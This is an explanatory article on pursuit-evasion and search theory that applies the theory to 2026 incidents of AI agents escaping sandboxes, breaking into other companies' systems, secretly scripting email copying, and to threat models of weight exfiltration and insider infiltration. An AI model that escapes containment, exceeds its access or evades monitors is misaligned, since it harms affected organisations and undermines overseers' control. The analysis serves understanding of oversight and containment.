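# Tracking and containing a single escaped agent: what theory, experiments, manhunts and AI incidents show

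## What it means to track and contain a single evader

In a search or pursuit problem, one or more *pursuers* try to find, follow or stop a single agent, the *evader*. A pursuer can be any person, vehicle, sensor operator or program. Police face this problem when a prisoner escapes, navies when a submarine leaves port unobserved, and air forces when an aircraft flies on without its pilot. In 2026 AI companies faced it too, when programs that act on their own left the computers their operators meant to keep them on. Mathematicians have studied abstract versions of the problem for decades, under the names pursuit-evasion and search theory.

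An evader need not intend to evade. A pilotless aircraft has no intent, and the intent of software is hard to establish. After the AI incidents of that summer, the expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blamed careless engineers and a system that did as it was told, and warned that "capability is not the same thing as intent". Intent matters to the people searching for the program only so far as it changes the program's behaviour. An evader that watches and reacts to its pursuers is harder to catch than one that drifts, but both can travel far before anyone looks.

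### Why the ratio of numbers predicts so little

A search for a single evader can occupy hundreds of people and still fail, though sometimes one officer ends it in a minute.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A prisoner walks out of an open gate and crosses flat country at 5 kilometres an hour. The guards notice an hour later, when he may be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. Three hundred searchers set out on foot at 3 kilometres an hour, and each effectively covers a strip 50 metres wide. The width of that strip, called the *sweep width*, measures how well a searcher detects while moving, and it shrinks in the dark and in undergrowth. With no overlap, the searchers together cover 45 square kilometres an hour. The circle is growing at that moment by 157 square kilometres an hour, so they lose ground from the start even though they outnumber him three hundred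 to one.

If the same prison were in a closed valley of 10 square kilometres, the same 300 people could sweep all of it in under 15 minutes. On the open plain, if one officer had a car and a clear view of the prisoner, the other 299 would not be needed.

Much of a large force guards places and never chases anyone. Posting two officers at each of a hundred road crossings around the clock, in three shifts, takes 600 people, whether one prisoner has escaped or five. The size of the force depends on the number of places to guard, so the number of pursuers per evader is a poor guide to who is winning.

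### Five tasks that come apart

The pursuers of an escaped prisoner have five separate jobs. *Detection* means noticing that an evader exists or has passed a given point, for example when the evening count is one short. *Attribution* means working out which agent caused an observed event, such as whether the missing man committed a burglary two villages away that night. *Localisation* means narrowing down where he is now. *Capture* means ending his freedom to act. In the mathematics, a pursuer captures the evader by reaching its position or coming within a set distance. *Containment* means keeping him inside a known boundary, or cutting him off from what he needs, without necessarily capturing him. For example, police can contain a man on an island by closing its only two bridges, even if they don't know where on the island he is.

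Succeeding at one job does not guarantee success at the next. Guards can know that someone is missing but not who, or know which marsh he is in but be unable to reach him.

Attribution gets the least attention of the five, and with software it may be the hardest. In November 2026 technical failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the Homeland Security Secretary said on television that an unnamed contact believed a superintelligence could be responsible, though the Secretary also said he was 98 per cent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft, so there was no evader to pursue.

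The *false alarm rate* is the share of innocent people or events that a monitor wrongly flags. Even a low rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand false alarms among a million travellers, and at most one correct alarm.

How far containment depends on detection is debatable. A prison wall can hold a prisoner whom nobody is watching, but nobody will know whether it has held, and once he is past it he cannot be contained until someone finds him. Ritika Verma goes further in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. She argues that people cannot contain what they cannot see, which is too strong if taken literally, and that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

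Capture can also look complete when it is not. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military systems, imagines an operator who suspends a logistics program after finding bad data. The screen confirms the order, but a second program, to which the first had delegated work, keeps issuing changes through another service. Under the article's test, accountable people have control if they can prevent, interrupt or contain such actions within the time the mission requires, and no one has to prove that the machine meant to defy anyone.

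### The variables that decide the outcome

Six things do most of the work that the ratio of numbers fails to do.

Relative speed is the most obvious factor. For a man on foot, it is his speed compared with a patrol car's. For a program, it is how many actions it can take in the minutes or days a person needs to read an alert and decide what to do.

What each side knows can matter more than speed. Pursuit is a chase if the pursuers can see the evader and a search if they cannot, and the two require different mathematics and usually very different forces. The evader's knowledge also matters, since a fugitive with a police radio can learn where the roadblocks are and avoid them.

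The size and shape of the space also matter. Mathematicians often treat the space as a network of junctions and passages. The *search number* of a network is the fewest searchers that are certain to find a hidden evader. The *cop number* is the fewest pursuers that are certain to catch a visible evader when the two sides take turns moving. In a corridor that forms a ring, a lone pursuer may follow an equally fast evader forever, and a lone searcher can never be sure that a hidden evader is not staying on the far side. Two are enough in either case, and a longer ring increases only the time they need.

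*Detection lag* is the time pursuers take to learn of an escape. On open ground, the search area grows with the square of the lag. If the guards in the example notice after three hours instead of one, the circle they have to search covers about 707 square kilometres, nine times the area after one hour.

Pursuers may not have to search at all if they control the supply of something the evader needs. A fugitive needs food and, before long, money or a friend's help, and an aircraft needs fuel.

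The last variable is whether the evader can copy itself. A computer worm can, unlike an escaped prisoner, so searchers have to find every copy, and capturing just one does very little to contain the worm.

### Where an AI agent is

An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on computer systems over many steps. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that these tools may include email, a web browser, code and other software, and that a person needs to intervene only occasionally. A language model on its own produces only text. An ordinary program passes it the task, then repeatedly reads the model's reply, carries out any command in it and returns the result. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this program relatively straightforward in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. The "swarms" in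 news reports are many such agents working at once.

The *model weights* are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. The largest models run on specialised processors in data centres. The program that carries out the model's commands may run in the same building or on a rented machine abroad, and the commands may take effect on a third computer that belongs to somebody else. The agent's location can therefore mean at least three things.

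Tracking an escaped agent can mean finding out which accounts it can access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, points out that whoever compromises an agent compromises every account whose credentials the agent holds. Pursuers narrow the agent's reach by revoking the passwords and keys to those accounts.

A single evader can mean a single machine, though perhaps only briefly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue, Broke Out of Testing Sandbox* quotes Hugging Face's description of an intruder working across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". A *sandbox* is an isolated computer environment, such as developers use to test software they do not yet trust. Pursuers who shut down one sandbox would have found the activity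 continuing in the next.

An agent's location can also mean where a copy of its weights is, and this location matters most for capture. While the only copy runs on the developer's processors, the developer can shut the agent down however far it has reached into other systems, provided someone at the developer knows it is loose. Shutting down those processors would not stop a second copy running on other hardware.

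### Four types of rogue activity

News reports in 2026 used "escape" for almost any of this. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), the AI safety writer Oliver Sourbut distinguished four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He feared that without these distinctions people would overreact in some ways and be complacent in others.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Sourbut compares it to the viruses, worms and phishing of human criminals, which he estimates cause trillions of dollars in damage a year but still considers largely manageable. Breaking out means leaving the environment the operators had confined the agent to. The two often happen together, but either can happen alone. Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese firm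 Moonshot, got out of a sandbox and attacked nobody, while models from Anthropic broke into companies after a testing partner had left the internet connection open by mistake. Scientific American notes that agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute did not break out when they sent malicious files to real people, because the institute had deliberately switched on the connection they used.

People who work on the problem commonly use "full escape" to mean that a copy of the weights runs on hardware the developer does not control. In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrusted models in check, describes how the weights leave the data centre, somebody or something runs them elsewhere, and further training removes the safety behaviour. Redwood contrasts this with a rogue deployment inside the developer's own systems, which is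 close to insider infiltration. A fully escaped model is like a prisoner living abroad with a new name and an income, while an infiltrator is like one who stays and gets a job in the prison's records office.

The records office may be the worse case for pursuers. The Future of Life Institute uses the term "synthetic insider threat" for an agent that pursues its own aims through access it legitimately holds. Perimeter defences don't stop such an agent because it is already inside, and each step it takes can be permissible on its own. It could also do harm before any public release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* observes that models inside AI companies increasingly write and monitor the code used to build their successors, and that a capable one could sabotage that work without doing anything dramatic.

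Sourbut judged in October that breaking in and breaking out "have happened already", and that full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Based on public reports, that was still true in early December 2026. On 30 November, Micah Miner's *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (2026) sorted the year's headlines into a containment failure, a misconfigured evaluation, a flaw in the trust between a coding tool and its host computer, and a controlled study with a decoy, none of which is a full escape. A newer case also belongs with the break-ins. In October some 40 agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI, according to AndreyEx's Russian-language page *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a report from the news site BleepingComputer. Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model was behind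 the agents.

It is harder to say whether the fourth type, insider infiltration, has happened. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in November that the agents of the July intrusion also "took control of a large part of OpenAI". This arguably qualifies if temporary control of the developer's own machines is enough, but the public record shows no lasting presence. Writing after the July intrusion, Redwood Research still treated a lasting foothold inside an AI company as something that coordinating agents could achieve in the near future. The Hindustan Times article also describes a smaller case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The absence of reports is weak evidence that no infiltration has succeeded, because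 a successful infiltrator would go undetected.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematicians can prove that a given number of pursuers is enough, or that no smaller number is. No other kind of evidence gives that certainty. But the proofs apply only to the evader and terrain described in their assumptions, and we need observations to tell whether a forest or a company network resembles those assumptions.

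Experiments and contests include practical problems that the proofs leave out, such as faulty sensors and tired people, and the organisers can repeat a trial with one thing changed. However, the arenas are small, and volunteers do not take the risks that a fugitive facing a life sentence would. Surveillance studies can measure how often cameras, phones or passers-by register a given person, and at what false alarm rate. But most people in such data are not hiding, and it takes more than a sighting in a database to make an arrest.

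Records of real hunts describe real stakes and real terrain. But journalists and official inquiries write up the long, expensive hunts, and hardly anyone documents escapees who are caught within minutes. Nobody can rerun a hunt with half the force either, so we cannot infer how many people were needed from how many took part.

Incident reports on machines and AI agents have a stronger form of the same bias, because unnoticed incidents go unreported. *Not Skynet — yet* reports that two of the three companies Anthropic's models broke into didn't know until Anthropic told them. Any average detection lag calculated from published cases covers only evaders that were eventually detected, so the average for all evaders is probably longer. The company that ran the agent is also often the main source for what the agent did.

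Exercises and expert analysis are the only ways to study a full escape before one happens. An exercise can reveal that nobody has the authority to order a shutdown. But because the organisers write the evader's moves, it cannot show how likely an escape is or how a real agent would respond to a shutdown order.

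## Theory: catching an evader the pursuers can see

In the best-known chase problem, a lion hunts a man in a circular arena. The two run equally fast, can always see each other and can turn on the spot. Alexander, Bishop and Ghrist, in *Capture Pursuit Games on Unbounded Domains*, attribute the problem to the mathematician Richard Rado, in the 1930s. The accepted answer was that the lion should stay on the straight line from the centre to the man and move outwards until he ran out of room. In 1952 Abram Besicovitch found a way for the man to run for ever without the lion touching him.

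The man runs in straight dashes. Before each dash, he notes where the lion is and sets off at a right angle to the line between them, in a direction that does not initially point away from the centre. The lion cannot intercept him, because the man runs along a short side of a right-angled triangle while the lion would have to cover the longest side in the same time. By Pythagoras' theorem, a dash of length s adds at most s² to the square of the man's distance from the centre. He therefore shortens his dashes in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These lengths add up to infinity, so he never has to stop. Their squares add up to only about 1.64, so he never reaches the wall if the first dash is short enough.

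The lion can still get as close as it likes. *A Pursuit-Evasion Toolkit* (Noori, Beveridge and Isler, 2015) cites a strategy that brings it within a distance r in a time that grows no faster than R log(R/r), where R is the radius of the arena. Halving r therefore adds only a limited amount of time.

Robotics researchers usually have the two sides take turns instead. The man moves up to one step, then the lion sees where he went and moves up to one step. The lion starts at the centre and on each turn moves back onto the line between the centre and the man, as far out as one step allows. Noori and colleagues use school trigonometry to show that each move adds at least 1 to the square of the lion's distance from the centre. In an arena with a radius of R steps, the lion therefore catches the man within R² rounds, or 10,000 rounds if R is 100.

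The length of the step makes the difference, because a lion that takes turns can catch any man who ends his move within one step of it. Police officers and missiles with warheads can also catch an evader from a short distance away, so staying barely out of contact is not enough to escape them. The distance at which a pursuer counts as having caught the evader is the *capture radius*, and several results below depend on whether it is zero.

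### Who reaches a point first

Starting in 1951, Rufus Isaacs developed a general theory of such chases, called differential games. Each side chooses its speed and direction at every moment. The pursuer tries to minimize some quantity, usually the time until capture, while the evader tries to maximize it. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side can do better by changing only its own. The pursuer's strategy guarantees a certain result or better against every possible evader, including one who plays badly.

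Isaacs treated whether the pursuers can force a capture and how long it takes as separate questions, and answered both with a partial differential equation over all possible positions of the players. The equation quickly becomes too large to solve numerically as players are added. *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles* (Yan, Mi and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at about five state variables, and three players on a plane already have six coordinates before any simplification. For this reason, much of the work on larger groups relies on geometry.

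The main geometric tool is the Apollonius circle, the boundary of the points that one player can reach before the other. Suppose the evader stands at the origin and a pursuer stands at distance d along the x-axis, running α times as fast, with α greater than 1. The evader reaches a point (x, y) first if α times his distance to it is less than the pursuer's distance to it. Squaring both sides gives

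α²(x² + y²) < (x − d)² + y².

Collecting terms and completing the square turns this into the interior of a circle with radius αd/(α² − 1), centred d/(α² − 1) from the evader on the side away from the pursuer. Yan and colleagues give the same formulas in vector form.

If a pursuer is 3 kilometres from a fugitive and moves twice as fast, the circle of places the fugitive can reach first has a radius of 2 kilometres. Its centre is 1 kilometre beyond the fugitive, as seen from the pursuer. If he runs directly towards the pursuer, they meet after he has covered 1 kilometre, and if he runs directly away, he covers 3 kilometres before he is caught. He can reach a wood or a border inside the circle, but a pursuer who responds correctly can stop him from reaching one outside it. The circle grows as the two speeds get closer, and when they are equal its edge is a straight line halfway between the two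 players. If the evader is faster, the circle surrounds the pursuer instead and contains the few places the pursuer can still reach first.

When there are several pursuers, the evader can safely reach only the area where his circles overlap. In *Value of Multiple-pursuer Single-evader Pursuit-evasion Game with Terminal Cost of Evader's Position*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) extend this to pursuers who are all faster than the evader but have different speeds and capture radii. They prove that the overlap determines the outcome when the sides compete over where the evader ends up, for instance how near he gets to a target he wants to attack. Isaacs' own example was a ship fleeing from two faster cutters. In *An Analytic Study of Pursuit Strategies*, Vlassakis (2020) describes the solution, in which all three vessels steer for the farther of the two points where the circles cross.

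### Surrounding an equally fast evader

On an open plain, a single pursuer can never catch an equally fast evader who keeps running away, but a group can if it surrounds him. In 1976 Boris Pshenichnyi proved that equally fast pursuers can force a capture exactly when the evader starts strictly inside their *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them all and released. Sun, Tsiotras and Yezzi (2019), in *Multiplayer Pursuit-Evasion Games in Three-Dimensional Flow Fields*, credit him with the conditions for the simplest form of the game, though Alexander and colleagues note that mathematicians have discovered and rediscovered the result in several settings.

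One half of the proof is easy. If the evader is outside the hull, a straight line separates him from all the pursuers. He can run directly away from that line, at a right angle to it, and no pursuer who is only as fast as he is will catch him.

If the pursuers surround the evader, each one matches the sideways part of his motion, which keeps the compass bearing between them constant, and uses its remaining speed to close the gap. When he runs away from a pursuer, that pursuer runs parallel to him and keeps up. When he runs at an angle θ of less than 90 degrees to the direction of a pursuer, the gap shrinks at 2 cos θ times his speed. Because the bearings stay fixed, the pursuers remain all around him, so he is always running towards at least one of them.

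If three pursuers are evenly spaced around the evader, each a kilometre away, one of them is always within 60 degrees of his heading. That pursuer's gap shrinks by at least a kilometre for every kilometre he runs. The three gaps total 3 kilometres at the start and none ever grows, so the pursuers catch him before he has run 3 kilometres.

The pursuers in this argument need a lot of information, because they have to match the evader's heading at the moment he chooses it. In Casini and Garulli's *A Family of Switching Pursuit Strategies for a Multi-Pursuer Single-Evader Game* (2024), the pursuers know only the current positions, but they have a capture radius. The condition for capture hardly changes. The evader loses if he is inside the hull of the pursuers' capture discs, and can escape forever if he is not. With a capture radius, two pursuers can be enough, because two discs enclose a strip,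 whereas the hull of two points is a line with no interior. The pursuers also have to coordinate, because capture is no longer certain if they all run straight at the evader, as untrained people probably would. Casini and Garulli fix this by having two of the pursuers switch at the right moment to the optimal two-person interception.

Walls help the pursuers. Alexander and colleagues treat the edge of the field as a kind of stationary pursuer. They prove that, in a turn-based game on a convex field, the pursuers can catch the evader exactly when it cannot move away from all of them and the edge at once. A lone pursuer can therefore catch an equally fast evader in the corner between two long walls that meet at a right angle, as long as the pursuer starts farther from both walls than the evader does. It could not do this on an open plain. Alexander and colleagues also corrected two earlier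 papers, whose strategy could send a pursuer to a point outside a narrow wedge-shaped field.

### How many pursuers take part in the capture

Pursuers faster than the evader don't need to surround him, since even one of them will eventually catch him. A larger group shortens the chase, but Pachter shows in *Many-on-one pursuit* that when the players start in general position, only one, two or three critical pursuers make the capture, however large the group. One pursuer runs the evader down from behind, two catch him in a pincer movement, or three corner him and arrive at the same instant.

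The result assumes that everybody plays optimally on an open plane and that capture means exact contact. Even under these assumptions, the other pursuers can still matter. A pursuer on the far side who never comes near the evader may be why the evader did not run that way, and removing that pursuer can open a longer escape route. For the final stage of a chase in which everyone is equally fast, Casini and Garulli give a test of when the others can stop. Once two pursuers can force a meeting at some point, and no other pursuer is closer to that point than they are, the others cannot change the time of capture.

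The theory is still incomplete. Casini and Garulli describe the problem of finding the quickest capture by three or more equally fast pursuers as unsolved. Researchers disagree even about the symmetrical case in which three faster pursuers start at the corners of an equilateral triangle with the evader in the middle. Earlier researchers concluded that the evader lasts longest by standing still, but Vlassakis found that an evader with a fifth of the pursuers' speed could last longer by moving back and forth with the right rhythm.

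### Slow pursuers and a fast evader

If the evader is faster than every pursuer, a ring of pursuers can still block every straight path out of the ring, and a short calculation gives the number needed.

Let the evader stand at the centre of the ring and run in a straight line at an angle θ to the direction of one of the pursuers. They can meet only if some point on his path is close enough for the pursuer to get there in time. By the sine rule, such a point exists exactly when sin θ is no greater than β, the pursuer's speed divided by the evader's. Each pursuer therefore covers a wedge of directions on either side. With n pursuers evenly spaced, the direction that is hardest to cover lies halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/n from each (180 degrees divided by n). The ring has no gap if

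β ≥ sin(π/n).

To block every straight exit, three pursuers need about 87 per cent of the evader's speed, six need half, and a hundred need about 3 per cent. In a ring of six with a radius of 1 kilometre, an evader who heads for the middle of a gap runs 1.15 kilometres before two pursuers, who have each run 0.58 kilometres, meet him. By the same formula, a hundred people walking at a little over 3 kilometres an hour could block a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour on any straight path.

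In 1976, Felix Chernousko proved that a faster evader who can turn freely can avoid exact contact with any finite number of slower pursuers, wherever they start. The evader goes around them. At very close range, an evader who is twice as fast as a pursuer can use half of his speed to hold the distance between them and still circle the pursuer at about 87 per cent of his full speed. The smaller the distance, the less time he needs to get past. With finitely many pursuers, he can, roughly speaking, make each dodge small enough to finish before the next pursuer gets in his way. The full proof also has to deal with pursuers who arrive together.

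This appears to contradict *Constraint Conditions of Successful Capture in Multi-Pursuers vs One-Evader Games*, which concludes that slower pursuers can always capture the evader. The paper requires a speed ratio above sin(π/n), an evader inside the polygon that the pursuers form, neighbouring Apollonius circles that touch or overlap, and robots that all see the whole field. If capture means exact contact, Chernousko's theorem rules out that conclusion. But the paper also relies on simulations, which have to count a capture at some distance greater than zero.

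A capture radius largely removes the conflict. If each pursuer can catch anything within 10 metres, 315 of them standing on a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre leave no gap, and the evader's speed no longer matters. They can walk inwards as slowly as they like, because the spaces between them only get smaller. The number needed is roughly π times the radius of the ring divided by the capture radius, so it doubles if the ring has to be twice as wide. Fewer pursuers can be enough if they shift sideways towards the gap the evader chooses. The sin(π/n) condition is best read as a minimum for blocking a straight run from the centre, and does not guarantee capture.

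Chernousko's evader must also be able to turn instantly, which a car or an aircraft at speed cannot do. Isaacs examined the trade-off between speed and turning in a game he called the homicidal chauffeur. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) describes it as a contest between a fast car with a limited turning circle and a slow pedestrian who can change direction at will. Either can win, depending on the speeds, the turning circle and the capture radius. A fast evader with a wide turning circle cannot make the tiny dodges in Chernousko's proof, and a slow pursuer with enough reach may stop him at a gap that a nimbler evader would slip through. Sun and colleagues cite a solution for the reverse case, in which fast but clumsy pursuers form a chain to trap an agile pedestrian.

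### Cops and robbers on networks

Streets and corridors limit where the players can go, and mathematicians model this with the game of cops and robbers. The cops choose their starting junctions, the robber then chooses his, and the two sides take turns. On each turn a player may move along one passage to the next junction or stay put, and all the players can see one another. The cop number is the fewest cops needed to guarantee catching the robber.

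On a complete graph, where a passage joins every pair of junctions, one cop wins on the first move. On a rectangular grid of streets, one cop is not enough. A robber in a corner has two exits, and a cop diagonally across the block can reach either exit in one move, but not the corner. The robber waits until the cop steps next to him, then leaves by the other exit.

Two cops can catch a robber they can see on a grid of any size. One gets into the robber's column and stays there by copying his sideways moves, and the other gets into his row and stays there by copying his moves up and down. Whenever the robber moves sideways, the cop in his row is free to advance, and whenever he moves up or down, the cop in his column is. If he stands still, both advance. The area left to him shrinks until he has nowhere to go. Searching the same grid for a hidden robber takes more people the wider the grid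 is.

Many street maps are *planar*, meaning they can be drawn on paper so that streets cross only at junctions. In 1984 Martin Aigner and Michael Fromme proved that three cops are enough to catch a robber on any planar network. Their proof relies on one cop being able to guard a whole shortest path between two junctions. Once in position, the cop can shadow the robber along the path and catch him as soon as he steps on it. Two cops guard two such paths with the robber trapped between them. The third cop then takes control of a new path through the enclosed area, which confines the robber to a smaller part and frees one of the other two cops to repeat the process. Noori and colleagues point out that the same method lets three pursuers catch an equally fast evader in any polygonal room with obstacles, where a single pursuer could chase him around a pillar forever.

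*Cops and robbers on planar directed graphs* (2015) describes the bound of three as sharp, meaning that some planar networks need three cops. One is the network formed by the edges of a dodecahedron, the solid with twelve pentagonal faces. Every junction has three exits, and no loop is shorter than five passages. Each cop can threaten at most one of the robber's exits, because threatening two would require a shorter loop, so two cops always leave the robber an exit.

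Flyovers and tunnels break the planar condition, but they add only a limited number of cops. *Cop numbers for subclasses of partial cubes* (2026) cites Bernd Schröder's bound of ⌊3g/2⌋ + 3 cops for a network of genus g. The genus is the smallest number of handles a surface needs for the network to fit on it without crossings. Each flyover adds at most one handle, so a city with ten flyovers never needs more than 18 cops.

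For networks in general, the argument about exits gives much larger numbers. If every junction has d exits and no loop is shorter than five passages, the robber can escape from any d − 1 cops. Such a network has at least d² + 1 junctions, because each junction has d neighbours and each neighbour leads to d − 1 further junctions, all of them different. So this argument cannot prove that a network with n junctions needs more than about √n cops. Some families of networks do need a fixed multiple of √n cops, and *Meyniel's Conjecture on the Cop Number* (Baird and Bonato, 2013) surveys them and adds new ones.

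Henri Meyniel conjectured in 1985 that some constant multiple of √n cops is enough for every connected network with n nodes. Nobody appears to have proved or refuted this by the summer of 2026. *On Meyniel's Conjecture in Random Hypergraphs*, from June 2026, treats it as the most important conjecture about the game, and *Cop numbers for subclasses of partial cubes*, from August, states that it remains open.

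The proven bounds are far weaker. *Cops and robber in graphs with bounded vertex cover number* (Bose, Esperet and colleagues, 2026) gives the best general upper bound as n/2^((1−o(1))√log n), where o(1) is a correction that vanishes as n grows. With logarithms to base 2 and the correction ignored, this is about 45,000 cops for a million junctions, compared with a constant multiple of 1,000 under the conjecture. Calculating the exact number for a particular network is rarely practical, because the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for large networks.

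A network with few hubs is easier to police. If every passage touches at least one of k hubs, placing a cop on each hub wins immediately, because the robber is always next to a hub. Bose and colleagues prove that somewhat fewer than k cops are enough when k is large. Their bound replaces n with k in the general bound, so it doesn't depend on the total number of junctions. This favours guarding the hubs over chasing the robber through the rest of the network.

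### Getting the ring into place

The guarantees are stronger once the pursuers have formed a ring around the evader. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (Patra, Surve and colleagues, 2026) gives three or more pursuers a rule that keeps a slower evader inside their convex hull until one of them catches him, whatever he does. While he is in the interior, every pursuer runs straight at him. If he reaches the line between two neighbouring pursuers, those two angle outwards so that the line moves at least as fast as he can, and the others keep running at him.

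Under this rule, the sum of all the distances to the evader shrinks at a rate of at least n(1 − μ), where n is the number of pursuers, each moving at speed 1, and μ is the evader's top speed. If the distances add up to V at the start and the capture radius is r, the chase lasts at most

(V − nr) / (n(1 − μ)).

In the simulations, three pursuers with a capture radius of 0.3 metres faced an evader who could move at 70 per cent of their speed. The formula guaranteed capture within 3.1 seconds. The pursuers caught four kinds of moving evader, including one steered by hand to imitate an erratic human, in 1.15 to 1.25 seconds. An earlier encirclement method took about 42 seconds against an evader who stayed close to the edge of the ring. But from the same starting positions, the formula's limit would rise to about 93 seconds if the evader had 99 per cent of the pursuers' speed, and at equal speed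 the formula gives no limit.

A single persistent pursuer would catch a strictly slower evader on an open plain. The ring also contains the evader during the chase, which is valuable if he could do damage outside it. The ring is necessary for capture only if the evader is at least as fast as the pursuers, and Patra and colleagues leave open the proof of timely capture in those cases.

They also assume that the evader is inside the ring when the chase begins, and call this standard in work that offers guarantees against unknown evaders. They suggest that faster pursuers could first form a wide ring around him, but have not analysed that stage. Against an equally fast evader, the guarantee depends mostly on this assumption, because pursuers who are all behind him can never get ahead of him. Some must already be in front or be brought there by a faster vehicle. A delayed start also makes him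 harder to surround. By the time the guards in the earlier example notice the escape, the circle that may contain the prisoner has a circumference of 31 kilometres. Three hundred people spread around it would stand about 105 metres apart, and he would still be walking while they took up their positions.

The pursuers also have to see the evader all the time. Patra and colleagues give every pursuer the exact current positions of the evader and the other pursuers, and leave noise and time delays to future research. In their simulated chase, even a position report only 0.43 seconds old leaves the evader's position uncertain by the full capture radius. Weintraub and colleagues quote Isaacs' view that restricting what the players know "appears to be the most vital area for future research". They list later attempts to do this, including a chase on a road network with sensors at some of the junctions.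 The pursuer in that chase cannot see the evader, and has to reach a sensor to learn whether and when the evader passed it.

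## Theory: searching for a hidden evader

During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman studied how aircraft crews could search for a submerged submarine without knowing its position. He worked in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, and *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces the theory of optimal search back to that group. Koopman's random search formula gives the chance that searchers have found a hidden evader by a given time.

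### The random search formula

Suppose n searchers, each with sweep width W, move at speed v through an area A. Together they cover an area of nWv per hour. In a very short time dt they cover nWv dt. If the evader is equally likely to be anywhere, and the searchers move without any pattern, their chance of finding him in that time is nWv dt/A. The chance that he is still hidden falls by this fraction in every short interval, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. By time t it has fallen to exp(−nWvt/A), so the chance that the searchers have found him is

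P(t) = 1 − exp(−nWvt/A).

The exponent is the area the searchers have covered, counting overlaps, divided by the total search area. When the two areas are equal, the chance of success is 63 per cent. Doubling the effort raises it to 86 per cent and tripling it to 95 per cent. The gains shrink because the searchers spend more of their time on ground already covered.

The 300 guards could sweep the closed valley of 10 square kilometres without overlap in 13 minutes. Searching at random, they would need 31 minutes for a 90 per cent chance of finding the prisoner and 61 minutes for 99 per cent. Each further tenfold reduction in the chance of missing the prisoner takes another half an hour.

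An organised sweep is clearly better than a random search if the evader stays still and the searchers see everything in their strips. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, makes the same point from everyday experience. But real searchers drift off their lines and overlook things, and a moving evader can walk back into a strip they have finished. These problems reduce the success of an organised sweep towards the level predicted by the random search formula.

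The formula also treats finding and recognising the evader as a single act. The Coast Guard guide separates them, because someone still has to interpret a blip on a radar screen. The International Ice Patrol's airborne radar detects both ships and icebergs, and its operators tell them apart by working out each object's course and speed. Searchers who must stop to inspect every blip cover less ground per hour than you would expect from their speed and sweep width.

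### When the area grows

A prisoner in open country is harder to find because A does not stay fixed. Suppose he leaves a known point at time zero with a top speed of u. At time s he may be anywhere in a disc of area πu²s², so the searchers' chance of finding him per hour is nWv/(πu²s²). If they start after a lag T, adding up these chances from T to a later time t gives an exponent of

(nWv/πu²) × (1/T − 1/t).

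As the search goes on, 1/t shrinks towards zero but 1/T stays the same. Even if the search never ends, the chance of ever finding him is only

P = 1 − exp(−nWv/(πu²T)).

In a fixed area, even a few searchers' chance of finding the evader approaches certainty the longer they search. This isn't true on open ground, because the disc of places the evader could have reached eventually grows faster than a fixed number of searchers can cover it.

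In *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, Washburn (1980) credits the formula to a 1971 paper by Paul Coggins. Naval analysts call the situation the flaming datum problem, after the burning ship that marks where a submarine must have been when it attacked.

Suppose the evader walks at 5 kilometres an hour and the search starts two hours after he leaves. The searchers also move at 5 kilometres an hour, and each has a sweep width of 100 metres. Under the formula, about 218 searchers are needed for an even chance of ever finding him, and about 723 for a 90 per cent chance. The number of searchers needed is proportional to the delay and to the square of the evader's speed.

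| Lag | Evader's speed | Searchers for a 50% chance | Searchers for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 km/h | 18 | 60 |
| 1 hour | 5 km/h | 109 | 362 |
| 2 hours | 5 km/h | 218 | 723 |
| 4 hours | 5 km/h | 436 | 1,447 |
| 2 hours | 10 km/h | 871 | 2,894 |

Most of the chance of finding him comes early in the search. After two hours, the 218 people have a 29 per cent chance of having found him. After 18 hours the chance is 46 per cent, and searching for ever would raise it only to 50 per cent. A commander who has found nothing after 18 hours should look for new information, because more hours of the same search are almost worthless.

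The formula also applies to the 300 guards on the open plain, who fell behind from the moment they set out. They still have a 44 per cent chance of finding the prisoner if they notice the escape after one hour, and a 17 per cent chance if they notice after three.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes the searchers are always spread evenly over the whole disc. But in the example they walk no faster than the evader, so if they set out on foot from the prison, they could never reach the edge of the disc. Somebody has to drive them into position and keep moving them as the disc grows. Otherwise, 218 searchers have a much worse chance of catching an evader who just keeps walking than the formula gives.

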